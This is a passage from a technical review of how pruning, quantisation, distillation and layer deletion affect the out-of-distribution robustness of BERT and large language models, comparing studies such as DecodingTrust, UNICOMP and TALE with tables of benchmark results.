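Du and colleagues summarise such differences with a measure they call relative bias:

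relative bias = [(ID − OOD) / ID for the compressed model] / [(ID − OOD) / ID for BERT-base]

Relative bias is above 1 exactly when the compressed model retains less of BERT-base's OOD score than of its ID score. On MNLI at 60% sparsity, the model retains 99.0% of the ID score and 88.3% of the HANS score, which gives a relative bias of 1.27.

Removing attention heads had a similar effect. Three versions of BERT-base without 28 of its 144 heads scored 84.0% to 84.2% on MNLI, almost the same as the full model, but only 53.7% to 55.5% on HANS.

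### Compression or just a smaller model?

The small model pretrained from scratch helps show how much of the OOD loss comes from compression itself. On HANS, DistilBERT lost 8.6 points compared with BERT-base and the model from scratch lost 7.6, so most of DistilBERT's loss there seems to come from its size. On FEVER, the model from scratch did better than DistilBERT on both OOD tests, but its ID score was also 1.3 points higher. On the PAWS sets, DistilBERT did better. Du and colleagues conclude that compression plays a significant role, but this comparison only weakly supports that conclusion.

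The evidence that pruning harms OOD performance beyond what lower general ability would explain is strongest at low sparsity. With 20% of its weights removed, BERT-base scored slightly higher than before on MNLI but 4.3 points lower on HANS, so lower general ability can't explain the drop. At 70% sparsity, the pruned model had almost the same MNLI score as the small model trained from scratch (81.8% and 81.6%) and the same HANS score (52.2%). On FEVER, their ID scores were also nearly equal, and the pruned model did better on both OOD tests. The heavily pruned BERT was therefore about as robust as an ordinary model of similar ability, at least on these two tasks. Comparing heavily pruned models only with BERT-base overstates the effect of pruning on robustness, although one small model is too little to establish a trend.

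The pruned models were already close to chance level (50%) on HANS, so their scores had little room to fall. Sym1, Sym2 and PAWS-QQP contain only about 700 examples each, so a single score has a margin of error of almost four points. The results on HANS, with 30,000 examples, and PAWS-Wiki, with 8,000, are more reliable. The published averages also don't show how much the three runs differed.

The pruned models had to recover from losing weights within the same five epochs (passes through the training data) that BERT-base used just to learn the task. Du and colleagues mention that longer fine-tuning can improve OOD accuracy, so part of the pruned models' drop in OOD accuracy might disappear with more training, though they did not test this.

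### Easy examples and a possible remedy

To explain the losses, Du and colleagues divided MNLI's own test pairs into easy and hard ones. A pair counted as easy if a separate model could predict its label from the second sentence alone. At 40% sparsity, the pruned BERT scored 91.0% on easy pairs and 74.9% on hard ones. At 85% sparsity, the gap grew from 16.1 to 22.7 points.

Du and colleagues interpret the wider gap as overfitting to shortcuts. It suggests that shortcuts survive pruning better than other skills, contrary to the hope that pruning would remove them. But a model at 85% sparsity is also weaker in general, and weaker models tend to lose more on hard examples. Du and colleagues stopped their main comparison at 70% sparsity because training became unstable beyond that point.

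Their remedy, Robust Model Compression (RMC), discourages the compressed model from becoming too confident on easy examples. It first prunes BERT to five sparsities and records the loss on each training example at each one. Examples whose loss hardly changes count as easy. RMC converts the variance of these losses, v, into a difficulty score:

d = α + (1 − α) · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

The hardest example gets a score of 1 and the easiest gets α, which is between 0.2 and 0.5 depending on the task. The compressed model then learns mainly from the probabilities of a fine-tuned BERT-base, after RMC has raised each probability to the power of the example's score and rescaled them to add up to 1. If BERT-base gives three labels probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, these stay the same for the hardest example but become about 69%, 21% and 10% for an example with a score of 0.5.

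RMC improved the OOD scores of both kinds of compressed model:

| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | Sym1 | Sym2 | PAWS-Wiki | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.2 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 48.9 | 34.7 |
| 40% sparsity, ordinary training | 84.0 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| 40% sparsity, RMC | 84.2 | 58.6 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 34.3 |
| MiniLM, ordinary training | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.0 |
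| MiniLM, RMC | 83.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 33.4 |

Some of this gain came from learning from BERT-base's probabilities, which raised the pruned model's HANS score to 56.2% without any smoothing. Smoothing every example equally raised it only to 56.5%, so adjusting the smoothing to each example seems to matter. Du and colleagues used the OOD sets only for the final tests, not to choose settings.

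The pruned models in these comparisons had the same sparsity, so sparsity alone doesn't determine how much OOD accuracy a model loses. But the published results don't include a dense BERT-base trained with RMC. RMC might have improved that model too, in which case the pruned model would still be less robust than a dense one trained the same way.

### Pruned networks that became more robust

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier studies had found losses because their pruning methods were unsuitable. They tested six methods on image classifiers of several sizes, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. Four of the methods build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could reach similar accuracy if trained on its own.

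| Methods | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional pruning | Remove the smallest weights during training, or afterwards with a short period of fine-tuning | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Rewinding | Train, remove some weights, go back to an early point in the training schedule and repeat | Moderately higher |
| Selection from random weights | Leave the weights at their random starting values and learn only which ones to remove | Often much higher |

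The rewinding methods also matched or slightly improved accuracy on in-distribution (ID) images. Selecting from random weights sometimes lowered ID accuracy slightly while raising OOD accuracy. The methods improved OOD accuracy itself, rather than only narrowing its gap with ID accuracy by making both worse. With these selection methods, larger networks also did better at high sparsity.

The paper's record scores are weaker evidence about pruning. Its best system reached 92.75% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.17% for the previous best, but it combined six pruned networks and trained them on altered images. Both techniques can improve robustness without pruning.

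The results for traditional methods agree with those of Hooker and colleagues, who also removed weights gradually during training. The results of Liebenwein and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because they found losses with a procedure close to rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute these losses to the use of small networks. That could explain the result for ResNet20, but VGG16 is much larger and its prune potential fell by almost as much.

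The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. VGG16's prune potential of 80.9% on corrupted images means that researchers could remove about four fifths of its weights with almost no drop in accuracy on those images. A network can therefore gain robustness at 50% sparsity and lose it at 95%, so the conclusion depends on which sparsity the researchers emphasise.

### Extra training and fewer weights

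Pruning with rewinding increases the amount of training as well as reducing the number of weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so reaching 95% sparsity took about 14 rounds, each with nearly a full course of training. Their dense comparison networks had only one course of training.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effects of pruning and extra training by repeating the whole rewinding procedure without removing any weights. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 retrained this way did as well as pruned versions that kept more than 1% of their weights. The extra training could therefore account for the improvement on ordinary test images.

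Removing weights itself improved test performance when some training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues gave a random share of the training images incorrect labels and chose the sparsity that worked best. Pruning improved VGG-16's test performance by 5.2 points with 15% wrong labels and by 34.6 points with 60%. The dense network fitted the wrong labels almost as closely as the correct ones, while the pruned network fitted the wrong labels much less closely. Making the network narrower had a similar effect, which suggests that the improvement came from having fewer weights.

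This supports part of the prediction that compression removes details that fit the training data too closely. But a network has to memorise random wrong labels one by one, whereas a shortcut works for many examples and may be among the last things a pruned network loses.

It could also explain why pruning can help in one case and hurt in another. A network with fewer weights may fit unusual training examples less closely, whether their labels are right or wrong. This helps if the examples are mislabelled and hurts if they are rare but correctly labelled, like the few MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule. The PIEs that Hooker and colleagues found included both kinds. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

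Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so their main comparison doesn't show whether extra training also explains the gains on corrupted images. A direct test would compare dense and pruned networks after equal amounts of training, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Extra training can't explain the gains from methods that select among random weights, because those methods never train the weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods improve robustness.

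### Choosing a subnetwork for its robustness

Which weights pruning keeps could affect robustness as much as how many it keeps. Even a network with 20 weights has 184,756 subnetworks of half its size, and there is no reason to expect them all to be equally robust. Magnitude pruning selects the one with the largest weights, regardless of how robust it is.

*A Win-win Deal* (2022) and *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) applied this idea to language models such as BERT, looking for subnetworks that are both small and robust. The existence of such subnetworks is consistent with the losses that Du and colleagues found, because their pruning rule did not select for robustness. Developers who use examples of a particular shift to find a subnetwork also need to test it on a different shift, since it may be robust only to the one they used.

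These explanations apply unevenly to large language models. Developers often prune such models without retraining them, so they can't rely on the benefits of rewinding. But large language models also have far more weights than any of these networks, so they may tolerate more pruning before they lose robustness.

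## Pruned and quantised large language models

Storing the weights of large language models in 4 bits has generally reduced their performance on shifted inputs only slightly, while removing half the weights has often reduced it a lot. Most of the tests have no in-distribution version of the same task, which makes it harder to tell whether performance drops more on shifted inputs than on familiar ones.

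### The DecodingTrust tests

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model based on the first LLaMA. They pruned each model to 2:4 sparsity with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, and quantised it to 8, 4 and 3 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. They measured ordinary ability with MMLU, and eight other qualities, including OOD robustness, with DecodingTrust.

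DecodingTrust's OOD score combines two tasks, each run with and without worked examples in the prompt. In one, the model labels film reviews rewritten in unusual wording as positive or negative. In the other, it answers questions about news events from 2020 to 2023. These events are meant to lie outside the model's knowledge, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so its pretraining data probably covered many of them. A change in the overall score can therefore reflect a change in how well a model handles unusual wording or in what it knows about recent news.

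With 8-bit quantisation, no score fell by three points or more. At 4 bits, the chat version of Llama 2 stayed within five points of the dense model on every measure. Pruning to 2:4 sparsity shrinks the model about as much as 8-bit quantisation, but it lowered scores by more than five points on at least three measures. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend quantisation over pruning at the same compression rate.

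The dense 7B version of Llama 2 Chat also beat the dense 13B version by more than five points on OOD robustness, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. On the news questions, the 13B model tended not to put the letter of its answer at the start of its response, and the test cut the response short and marked it wrong. The 7B and 70B versions did not have this problem. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models generalise worse. The scoring problem also makes the effect of quantisation on the 13B model's news answers hard to measure, since the dense model's score was already too low.

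### A 30-point drop at 3 bits

GPTQ at 3 bits caused the largest OOD loss, lowering the OOD score of Llama 2 13B Chat by about 30 points but its MMLU score by only about 8. AWQ at 3 bits lowered the OOD score by at most 5 points and the MMLU score by about 3.

The fall of 30 points, compared with one of 8, may be weaker evidence of an additional OOD loss than it seems. Hong and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the GPTQ model no longer followed the instruction to answer "negative" or "positive". It wrote "neg" or "pos", or nothing. To test whether the quantised models had a general problem with following instructions, they ran them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 grades the responses from 1 to 10.

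| Method | 16 bits (dense) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 7.00 | 6.85 | 6.55 | 2.89 |
| AWQ | 7.00 | 6.99 | 6.73 | 6.42 |

The 3-bit GPTQ model had become bad at following instructions even on MT-Bench, whose text isn't unusual. A model that writes "neg" about a negative review in Shakespearean English may still have understood the review. Most of the 30-point loss could therefore come from formatting errors, which would also appear on the original reviews. Two checks would settle this: giving the model the original reviews with the same instruction, and accepting "neg" as a correct answer. MMLU can't replace the first check because it is a different task with a different answer format.

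When the prompt included worked examples, the quantised models classified the rewritten reviews about as well as the dense model. This result also supports that reading, because examples show the model what an answer should look like and so would help most if the format was the problem.

The failure may still be an OOD failure relative to the calibration data. Hong and colleagues suggest that GPTQ overfits its calibration sample and distorts the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. Instructions and short labels would be rare in a sample of ordinary web pages. At 3 bits, GPTQ's scores on some measures also varied by up to 15 points between random calibration samples.

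DecodingTrust has another test relevant to whether compression removes shortcuts. The prompt contains worked examples in which one of the HANS shortcuts predicts the label, and the model must then answer a new question correctly despite those examples. Accuracy fell as the number of bits fell, especially with GPTQ. The models answered most of these questions normally, so the format is a less likely explanation for the drop. The result doesn't suggest that quantisation makes a model less dependent on shortcuts.

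### OOD scores that moved in opposite directions

Later comparisons used newer models and more tests. LLMCBench, a benchmark from 2024, showed that quantised models generally do better than pruned ones on multiple-choice knowledge questions. But its reliability tests covered only truthfulness and adversarial inputs, so it adds little evidence on OOD generalisation.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Its OOD tests come from TrustLLM, another collection of reliability tests. The table shows the combined OOD score for LLaMA-3.1-8B and the share of the dense model's performance that each compressed model retained on three kinds of test.

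| | Dense | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined OOD score | 76.99 | 59.05 | 68.53 | 74.42 |
| OOD retention | | 76.7% | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Knowledge retention | | 83.7% | 85.5% | 99.9% |
| Reasoning retention | | 40.2% | 47.5% | 81.2% |

"Knowledge" is the average score on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. "Reasoning" covers the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the harder ones in MATH-500, and the difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

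The share of its OOD score that the model pruned with Wanda lost was about seven percentage points larger than the share of its knowledge score. For the 4-bit model, the difference was about three points. The model pruned with SparseGPT retained slightly more of its OOD score than of its knowledge score. None of the three lost a larger share of its OOD score than of its reasoning score. Whether compression harms OOD performance more than ordinary ability therefore depends on which ability is the baseline, and neither is the right one, because the OOD tests involve different tasks from both.

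The OOD score also hides large differences between its parts. On 400 product reviews from Flipkart, Wanda raised the score from 92.18 to 93.76, a change within the margin of error. On 100 medical cases from DDXPlus, it lowered the score from 79.51 to 46.15. The margin of error with so few cases is about ten points either way, but the 33-point drop is much too large to be noise.

Both datasets are only assumed to be OOD, as they were when Yang, Tab and colleagues used them to test Llama 2. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since the opinion in most product reviews is obvious, whereas a diagnosis requires the model to weigh several symptoms together. Pruning could therefore do more harm on DDXPlus because the task is harder, even if its text is no less familiar than Flipkart's. The model retained 58% of its DDXPlus score, between its knowledge retention and its reasoning retention.

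The third dataset, ToolE, consists of 241 requests that call for an external tool. A high score on it probably means that the model recognised requests it could not fulfil, not that it generalised. Von Rad and colleagues list a subtask called OOD detection, which they score with a classifier that separates safe responses, such as refusals, from harmful ones. This subtask is almost certainly ToolE, because Flipkart and DDXPlus have correct labels and don't need such a classifier.

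Wanda seems to have lowered the ToolE score too. The average of the Flipkart and DDXPlus scores fell by 15.9 points, and the combined score fell by 17.9. If the combined score weights Flipkart and DDXPlus equally, the ToolE score must have fallen by more than 17.9 points. Some of the apparent OOD loss is therefore a change in when the model declines to answer.

### Robustness compared with general ability

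Von Rad and colleagues also report a broader robustness score, which averages retention on the OOD tests and on tests with noisy or altered inputs. The score allows a comparison of more methods and both models.

| Method | LLaMA, knowledge | LLaMA, robustness | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 84.3 | 90.4 | 96.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
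| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 97.4 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 96.6 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 101.6 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 102.9 |

All eight pruned models retained more of their robustness score than of their knowledge score. Across all 17 compressed models, robustness retention correlated strongly with performance retention, but safety retention did not. This is roughly what one would expect if pruning weakened the models in general. The comparison does not measure effective robustness, because the robustness and knowledge scores come from different tasks.

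Two Nvidia models, made by heavily pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B and then distilling it, are exceptions. The one with fewer layers retained 92% of the knowledge score but only 84% of the robustness score, and the one with narrower layers retained 95% and 79%. A third distilled model, which other researchers made from Qwen-2.5-7B, retained 92% of the knowledge score and 102% of the robustness score, so distillation doesn't always reduce robustness more than knowledge.

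The tests in other languages are closer to a matched comparison, because they use translations of the same kind of exam question. They are also relevant to the prediction that pruning removes rarely used abilities first. Von Rad and colleagues divided the languages into ten with plenty of text available, such as English and Spanish, and five with less, such as Swahili and Yoruba. They found no consistent additional loss in the second group. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda at 50% sparsity lowered the average by about 15 points in both groups, from 60.28% to 45.05% in the first and from 47.45% to 31.75% in the second.

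The results change after correcting for guessing. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The pruned model kept 57% of the original model's accuracy above that level in the first group of languages and 30% in the second. By this measure, all eight pruned versions of LLaMA and Qwen retained less in the languages with less text, while the 4-bit GPTQ version of LLaMA retained more. This is some evidence that pruning does additional damage to less common abilities, but it depends on the choice of measure, and a model's ability in a language may be fragile simply because it was weak to begin with.

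Guessing also raises the average reasoning score. After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B retained about 25% of its original score on both GSM8K and MATH-500 but 70% on GPQA-Diamond, which raised the average to 40%. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 33.33% to 23.30%, about what guessing would give. Calibrating SparseGPT on mathematics and science questions instead of web text raised the pruned LLaMA's GSM8K score from 36.92% to 55.04%, so some of the loss in reasoning comes from the choice of calibration data.

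### Why generation suffers more than multiple choice

The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, while GSM8K and MATH-500 require the model to write out a solution. Pruned models may therefore do worse on GSM8K and MATH-500 partly because of the answer format, not only because reasoning is harder. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this difference by removing either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B. Attention layers contain the attention heads, and MLP layers process each word's representation separately.

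| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Guessing would give about 40% on the multiple-choice tests. The model without eight MLP layers kept more than four fifths of its accuracy above that level, but less than 4% of its score on the generation tests. Correct guesses can't explain a difference that large.

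He and colleagues explain the effects of pruning through the steps by which a model chooses a token. The last layer produces an internal representation of the text so far, which is a list of numbers. The model turns this into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The researchers pruned one layer at a time and measured how much the representation, the logits and the probabilities changed. The representation and the logits usually stayed very similar to those of the unpruned model, but the probabilities often changed a great deal.

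To see why, let p be the dense model's probabilities and Δz the changes that pruning makes to the logits. The pruned model's probability for token i is then

qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(Δzᵢ / T) / E_p[exp(Δz / T)]

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and E_p is an average weighted by p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average of ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) weighted by p. Inserting the formula for qᵢ gives

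KL(p‖q) = ln E_p[exp(Δz / T)] − E_p[Δz] / T

For small changes, the first term is about E_p[Δz] / T plus half the variance of Δz / T. The averages cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / 2T²

Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect. Pruning matters when it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

Suppose that three tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 8, and pruning changes them to 9.5, 9.8 and 8. The two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.998, which means that they point in almost the same direction. But the probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 39%, 52% and 9%. The second token is now the most likely, so the model would continue a text differently.

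A multiple-choice test often compares only the logits of the option letters. If the first and third tokens in the example were the letters A and B, the model would choose A both before and after pruning. He and colleagues found that the option letters were usually not among the most likely tokens, and that pruning changed the letters' probabilities less than those of the most likely tokens.

Errors also build up in longer texts. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so one wrong token can lead to others.

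The build-up of errors probably explains only part of the decline. Answers in NQ-Open are only a few words long, yet removing eight MLP layers cut the score from 27.9 to 2.0. Competition between all the tokens in the vocabulary matters even for short answers. Some of the models had also stopped producing sensible text. With eight attention layers removed, Qwen-2.5-7B answered a simple question about hair clips with random symbols and digits.

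The results of He et al. show that the answer format can create the appearance of an OOD failure. They are not evidence of an actual one, because the study used ordinary benchmarks. If researchers measure ID accuracy with multiple-choice questions and OOD accuracy with written answers, a pruned model will seem to lose more on the OOD test even if the shift has no effect. Comparing MMLU with DecodingTrust's OOD tests carries this risk, because the DecodingTrust tests require the model to write its answer in a particular form.

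### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

A compressed model's answers can change even when its multiple-choice accuracy doesn't fall. Mistral-7B scored half a point higher on average without eight of its attention layers, but its answers may still have differed from the full model's. Suppose a dense model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. If compression makes it fail 60 of those and get 60 others right, its accuracy is still 70%, although 12% of its results have changed. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes "flips" and reports that they occur in compressed models even when accuracy is similar.

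Hooker and colleagues had found the same thing in image classifiers after storing the weights in 16 bits. Quantisation can also cause larger changes in behaviour. When Hong and colleagues quantised Llama 2 13B Chat to 4 bits with GPTQ, its score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 76.3, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

Flips matter for OOD generalisation because they may not occur at random. A small change in the logits is most likely to alter an answer when the dense model was almost undecided between two options. If a model is less certain about unfamiliar inputs, compression will probably cause more flips on those inputs. Accuracy would fall only if more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so the OOD score can stay the same even when many answers change.

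Researchers could test this by counting each kind of flip on matched ID and OOD questions. A higher rate on the OOD questions would show that compression makes the model less predictable on unfamiliar inputs, even if its accuracy there did not change. Developers who rely on a dense model's tested behaviour would want to know this before replacing the model with a compressed version.

### Small models compared with compressed ones

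A developer whose hardware has limited memory can use either a small model or a compressed version of a larger one. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two options using tests from TrustLLM. Its robustness score combines results on noisy inputs, OOD detection and OOD generalisation, so it doesn't isolate any one of them.

| Model | Robustness score |
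|---|---|
| MobiLlama, 0.5B | 48.02 |
| H2O-Danube3, 0.5B | 56.85 |
| SmolLM2, 0.36B | 60.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 62.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 67.34 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 68.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, dense | 69.38 |

At 4 bits, the weights of the 1.5B model take up about 0.75 GB, compared with 1 GB for the 0.5B model at 16 bits. The quantised model is also more robust on these tests, but Lin and colleagues estimate that it usually takes up to one and a half times as long to produce each token.

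They also pruned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found clear losses in robustness. Von Rad and colleagues tested two of these models, so the results can be compared by how much of the dense model's robustness score each pruned version retained.

| Pruned model | Von Rad and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda, 50% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 50% | 93.0% | 84.6% |
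| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda, 2:4 | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda, 50% | 96.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 50% | 96.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda, 2:4 | 97.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 96.6% | 79.6% |

The largest difference is 17 percentage points, for the same model, method and sparsity. The two teams combined the tests in slightly different ways and used different calibration data, web text in one case and Wikipedia in the other. Williams and Aletras had found that SparseGPT usually does worse on tasks after calibration on Wikipedia. With the lower figures, robustness retention is sometimes above and sometimes below the knowledge retention that von Rad and colleagues measured, so the finding that pruned models keep more robustness than knowledge is not very secure.

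Quantising to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered the robustness score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 69.38 to 67.01 and that of the 3B version from 68.79 to 68.65. This level of quantisation therefore does not always cause the failure seen in the 3-bit Llama 2 model.

Lin and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-7B into the 3B model, which raised the smaller model's robustness score from 68.79 to 69.88. They attribute the gain to learning from a more reliable model, but the 7B model scored only 67.05 on robustness, less than the 3B model did before distillation. The gain could instead come from the additional training on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Training the 3B model on the same data without a teacher would help distinguish between the two explanations.

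### Whether larger models tolerate compression better

Larger models usually lose less performance when compressed by the same proportion. Sun and colleagues found this for LLaMA models pruned with Wanda, and results from LLMCBench suggest the same. Von Rad and colleagues measured the loss on GSM8K for six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives each dense model's score and the share of that score each compressed version kept, calculated from their results.

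| Weights | Dense score | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 12% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| 1.7B | 69.0 | 18% | 26% | 72% | 98% |
| 4B | 84.5 | 68% | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| 8B | 88.0 | 72% | 72% | 99% | 97% |
| 14B | 89.3 | 88% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 32B | 71.7 | 101% | 1% | 91% | 78% |

The share of the score that models kept after pruning with Wanda rose from 12% at 0.6 billion weights to 88% at 14 billion. The 32B model broke this pattern, but even its dense version did worse than the 4B model, so something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format, was probably lowering its score. After pruning with SparseGPT, the 32B model solved almost no problems, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.02 to 7.91, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether a pruned model can still solve problems.

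Newer large models can also be hard to prune. Pruning with SparseGPT raised the perplexity of Llama 3 70B from 2.59 to 7.55, which left it hardly better at predicting text than the pruned Llama 3.1 8B, at 7.73. One possible reason is that developers now train models on more text, so fewer weights may be redundant, but these results don't test that.

There is less evidence on shifted inputs. In tests by Lin and colleagues, quantising Qwen2.5 to 4 bits with AWQ lowered the robustness score by 9.1 points at 0.5B, 0.7 at 1.5B and 0.3 at 3B, and raised it by 0.6 at 7B. With GPTQ, the score barely fell at 0.5B and fell by two points at 1.5B. For Llama 3.2, AWQ lowered the score more at 3B (7.6 points) than at 1B (5.3). Larger models may well tolerate quantisation better on shifted inputs too, but the pattern is irregular and the score also measures things other than OOD generalisation.

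A higher tolerance for compression doesn't always make the larger model the better choice. LLaMA-3.1-8B, pruned to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, has about 4 billion weights left and scored 36.92% on GSM8K and 48.33% on MMLU, while the unpruned Llama 3.2 3B scored 72.55% and 62.18%. The Qwen2.5 models were closer, with 74.91% and 66.65% for the pruned 7B model and 79.00% and 65.48% for the unpruned 3B one. LLaMA-3.1-8B did much better with quantisation than with pruning. At 4 bits it needs slightly less memory than Llama 3.2 3B at 16 bits, and with AWQ it scored about the same, at 73.31% on GSM8K and 61.22% on MMLU.

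These comparisons use ordinary tests, so they don't show which model would do better under a distribution shift. To find out, researchers would need to give dense and compressed models of several sizes the same task on familiar and unfamiliar data, with the same answer format for both.

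## Removing layers to improve results on shifted inputs

Developers use pruning methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT to shrink a model while changing its outputs as little as possible, and its scores usually fall. They can also prune a model to make it better at one task. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALE, which deletes whole layers and often raises accuracy without retraining. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same four researchers and others, claims that these gains occur only on OOD data. If so, deleting layers might make a model more robust with little compute.

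### How TALE chooses layers

TALE uses labelled examples from the target task, called the validation set, to find layers whose addition to the model's running total does harm:

1. Delete one layer, measure the model's accuracy on the validation set, and put the layer back. Do this for every layer.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat both steps with the layers that remain, and stop when no further deletion helps.

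In their own experiments, Naim and colleagues kept deleting layers until accuracy was 8% below the original, in case a later deletion made up for the loss, but none did. They needed about 500 validation examples for a stable choice of layers, and one to three hours on a single GPU.

There are 201,376 ways to delete five of a model's 32 layers. TALE selects five after testing only 150 versions of the model, so it can miss the best combination.

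Deleting five layers from Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 87.00% to 90.55%. Deleting one layer raised its MMLU score from 54.87% to 59.90%. The largest gain was on a harder selection of GSM8K problems, where deleting the third layer raised the score from 15.07% to 37.08%.

Some of these gains may come from following the answer format better. Lucie 7B, a French-English model, scored 21.36% on MMLU before pruning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had to answer with a single letter, and the low score suggests that it often wrote something else. Removing eight layers raised its score to 42.98%, and part of that gain could reflect better formatting, the reverse of what happened to Llama 2 after 3-bit quantisation.

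### A test with known training data

To find out whether the gains depend on a distribution shift, Sharma and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model from scratch. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow a rule

y = ax + b

and the model has to predict y for a new x. In training, a and b were random numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers then widened the range and applied TALE separately to each one. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

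| Range of a and b | Full model | Pruned for (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), ID | 0.000008 | 0.011770 |
| (−2, 2), OOD | 0.040535 | 0.034397 |

When the validation data came from the training range, TALE could not delete any layer without raising the error. When the validation data came from (−2, 2), TALE cut the error on that range by 15% but made the in-distribution error about 1,500 times larger. The model therefore relied on the deleted layers for inputs from the training range.

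The gain on unfamiliar rules is probably larger than 15%. About a quarter of the rules drawn from (−2, 2) have both coefficients between −1 and 1, so they are familiar. If the pruned model has its usual in-distribution error on that quarter, its error on the rest must be about 22% lower than the full model's. But pruning removed little of the error caused by the shift. The pruned model's error on (−2, 2) was still more than 4,000 times the full model's in-distribution error.

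Deleting layers also did not help on every shifted range. On the range (−1.5, 1.5), the full model's error was already more than 200 times its in-distribution error, but TALE found no layer whose deletion reduced it. Deletion first helped at (−1.6, 1.6).

The largest improvements come from another small model, which Sharma and colleagues trained on polynomials and tested on the Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²). With the widest range of inputs, (−5, 5), deleting eight of the 12 layers cut the error by 97%, to 0.082. However, the function is close to zero almost everywhere on that range, so always answering zero would give an error of only about 0.031. The full model's error was so large that the pruned model was still useless after this reduction. On the narrower range (−1, 1), the pruned model did have a lower error than always answering zero.

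### Fine-tuned language models

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on either mathematics or programming. They treated the fine-tuning task as ID and other benchmarks as OOD. The table shows the paper's reported accuracy before and after TALE.

| Fine-tuned on | Test | 8B | 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 (ID) | 87.5 → 87.5 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
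| | MMLU mathematics | 36.7 → 44.1 | 47.0 → 54.0 |
| | BoolQ | 83.7 → 86.7 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
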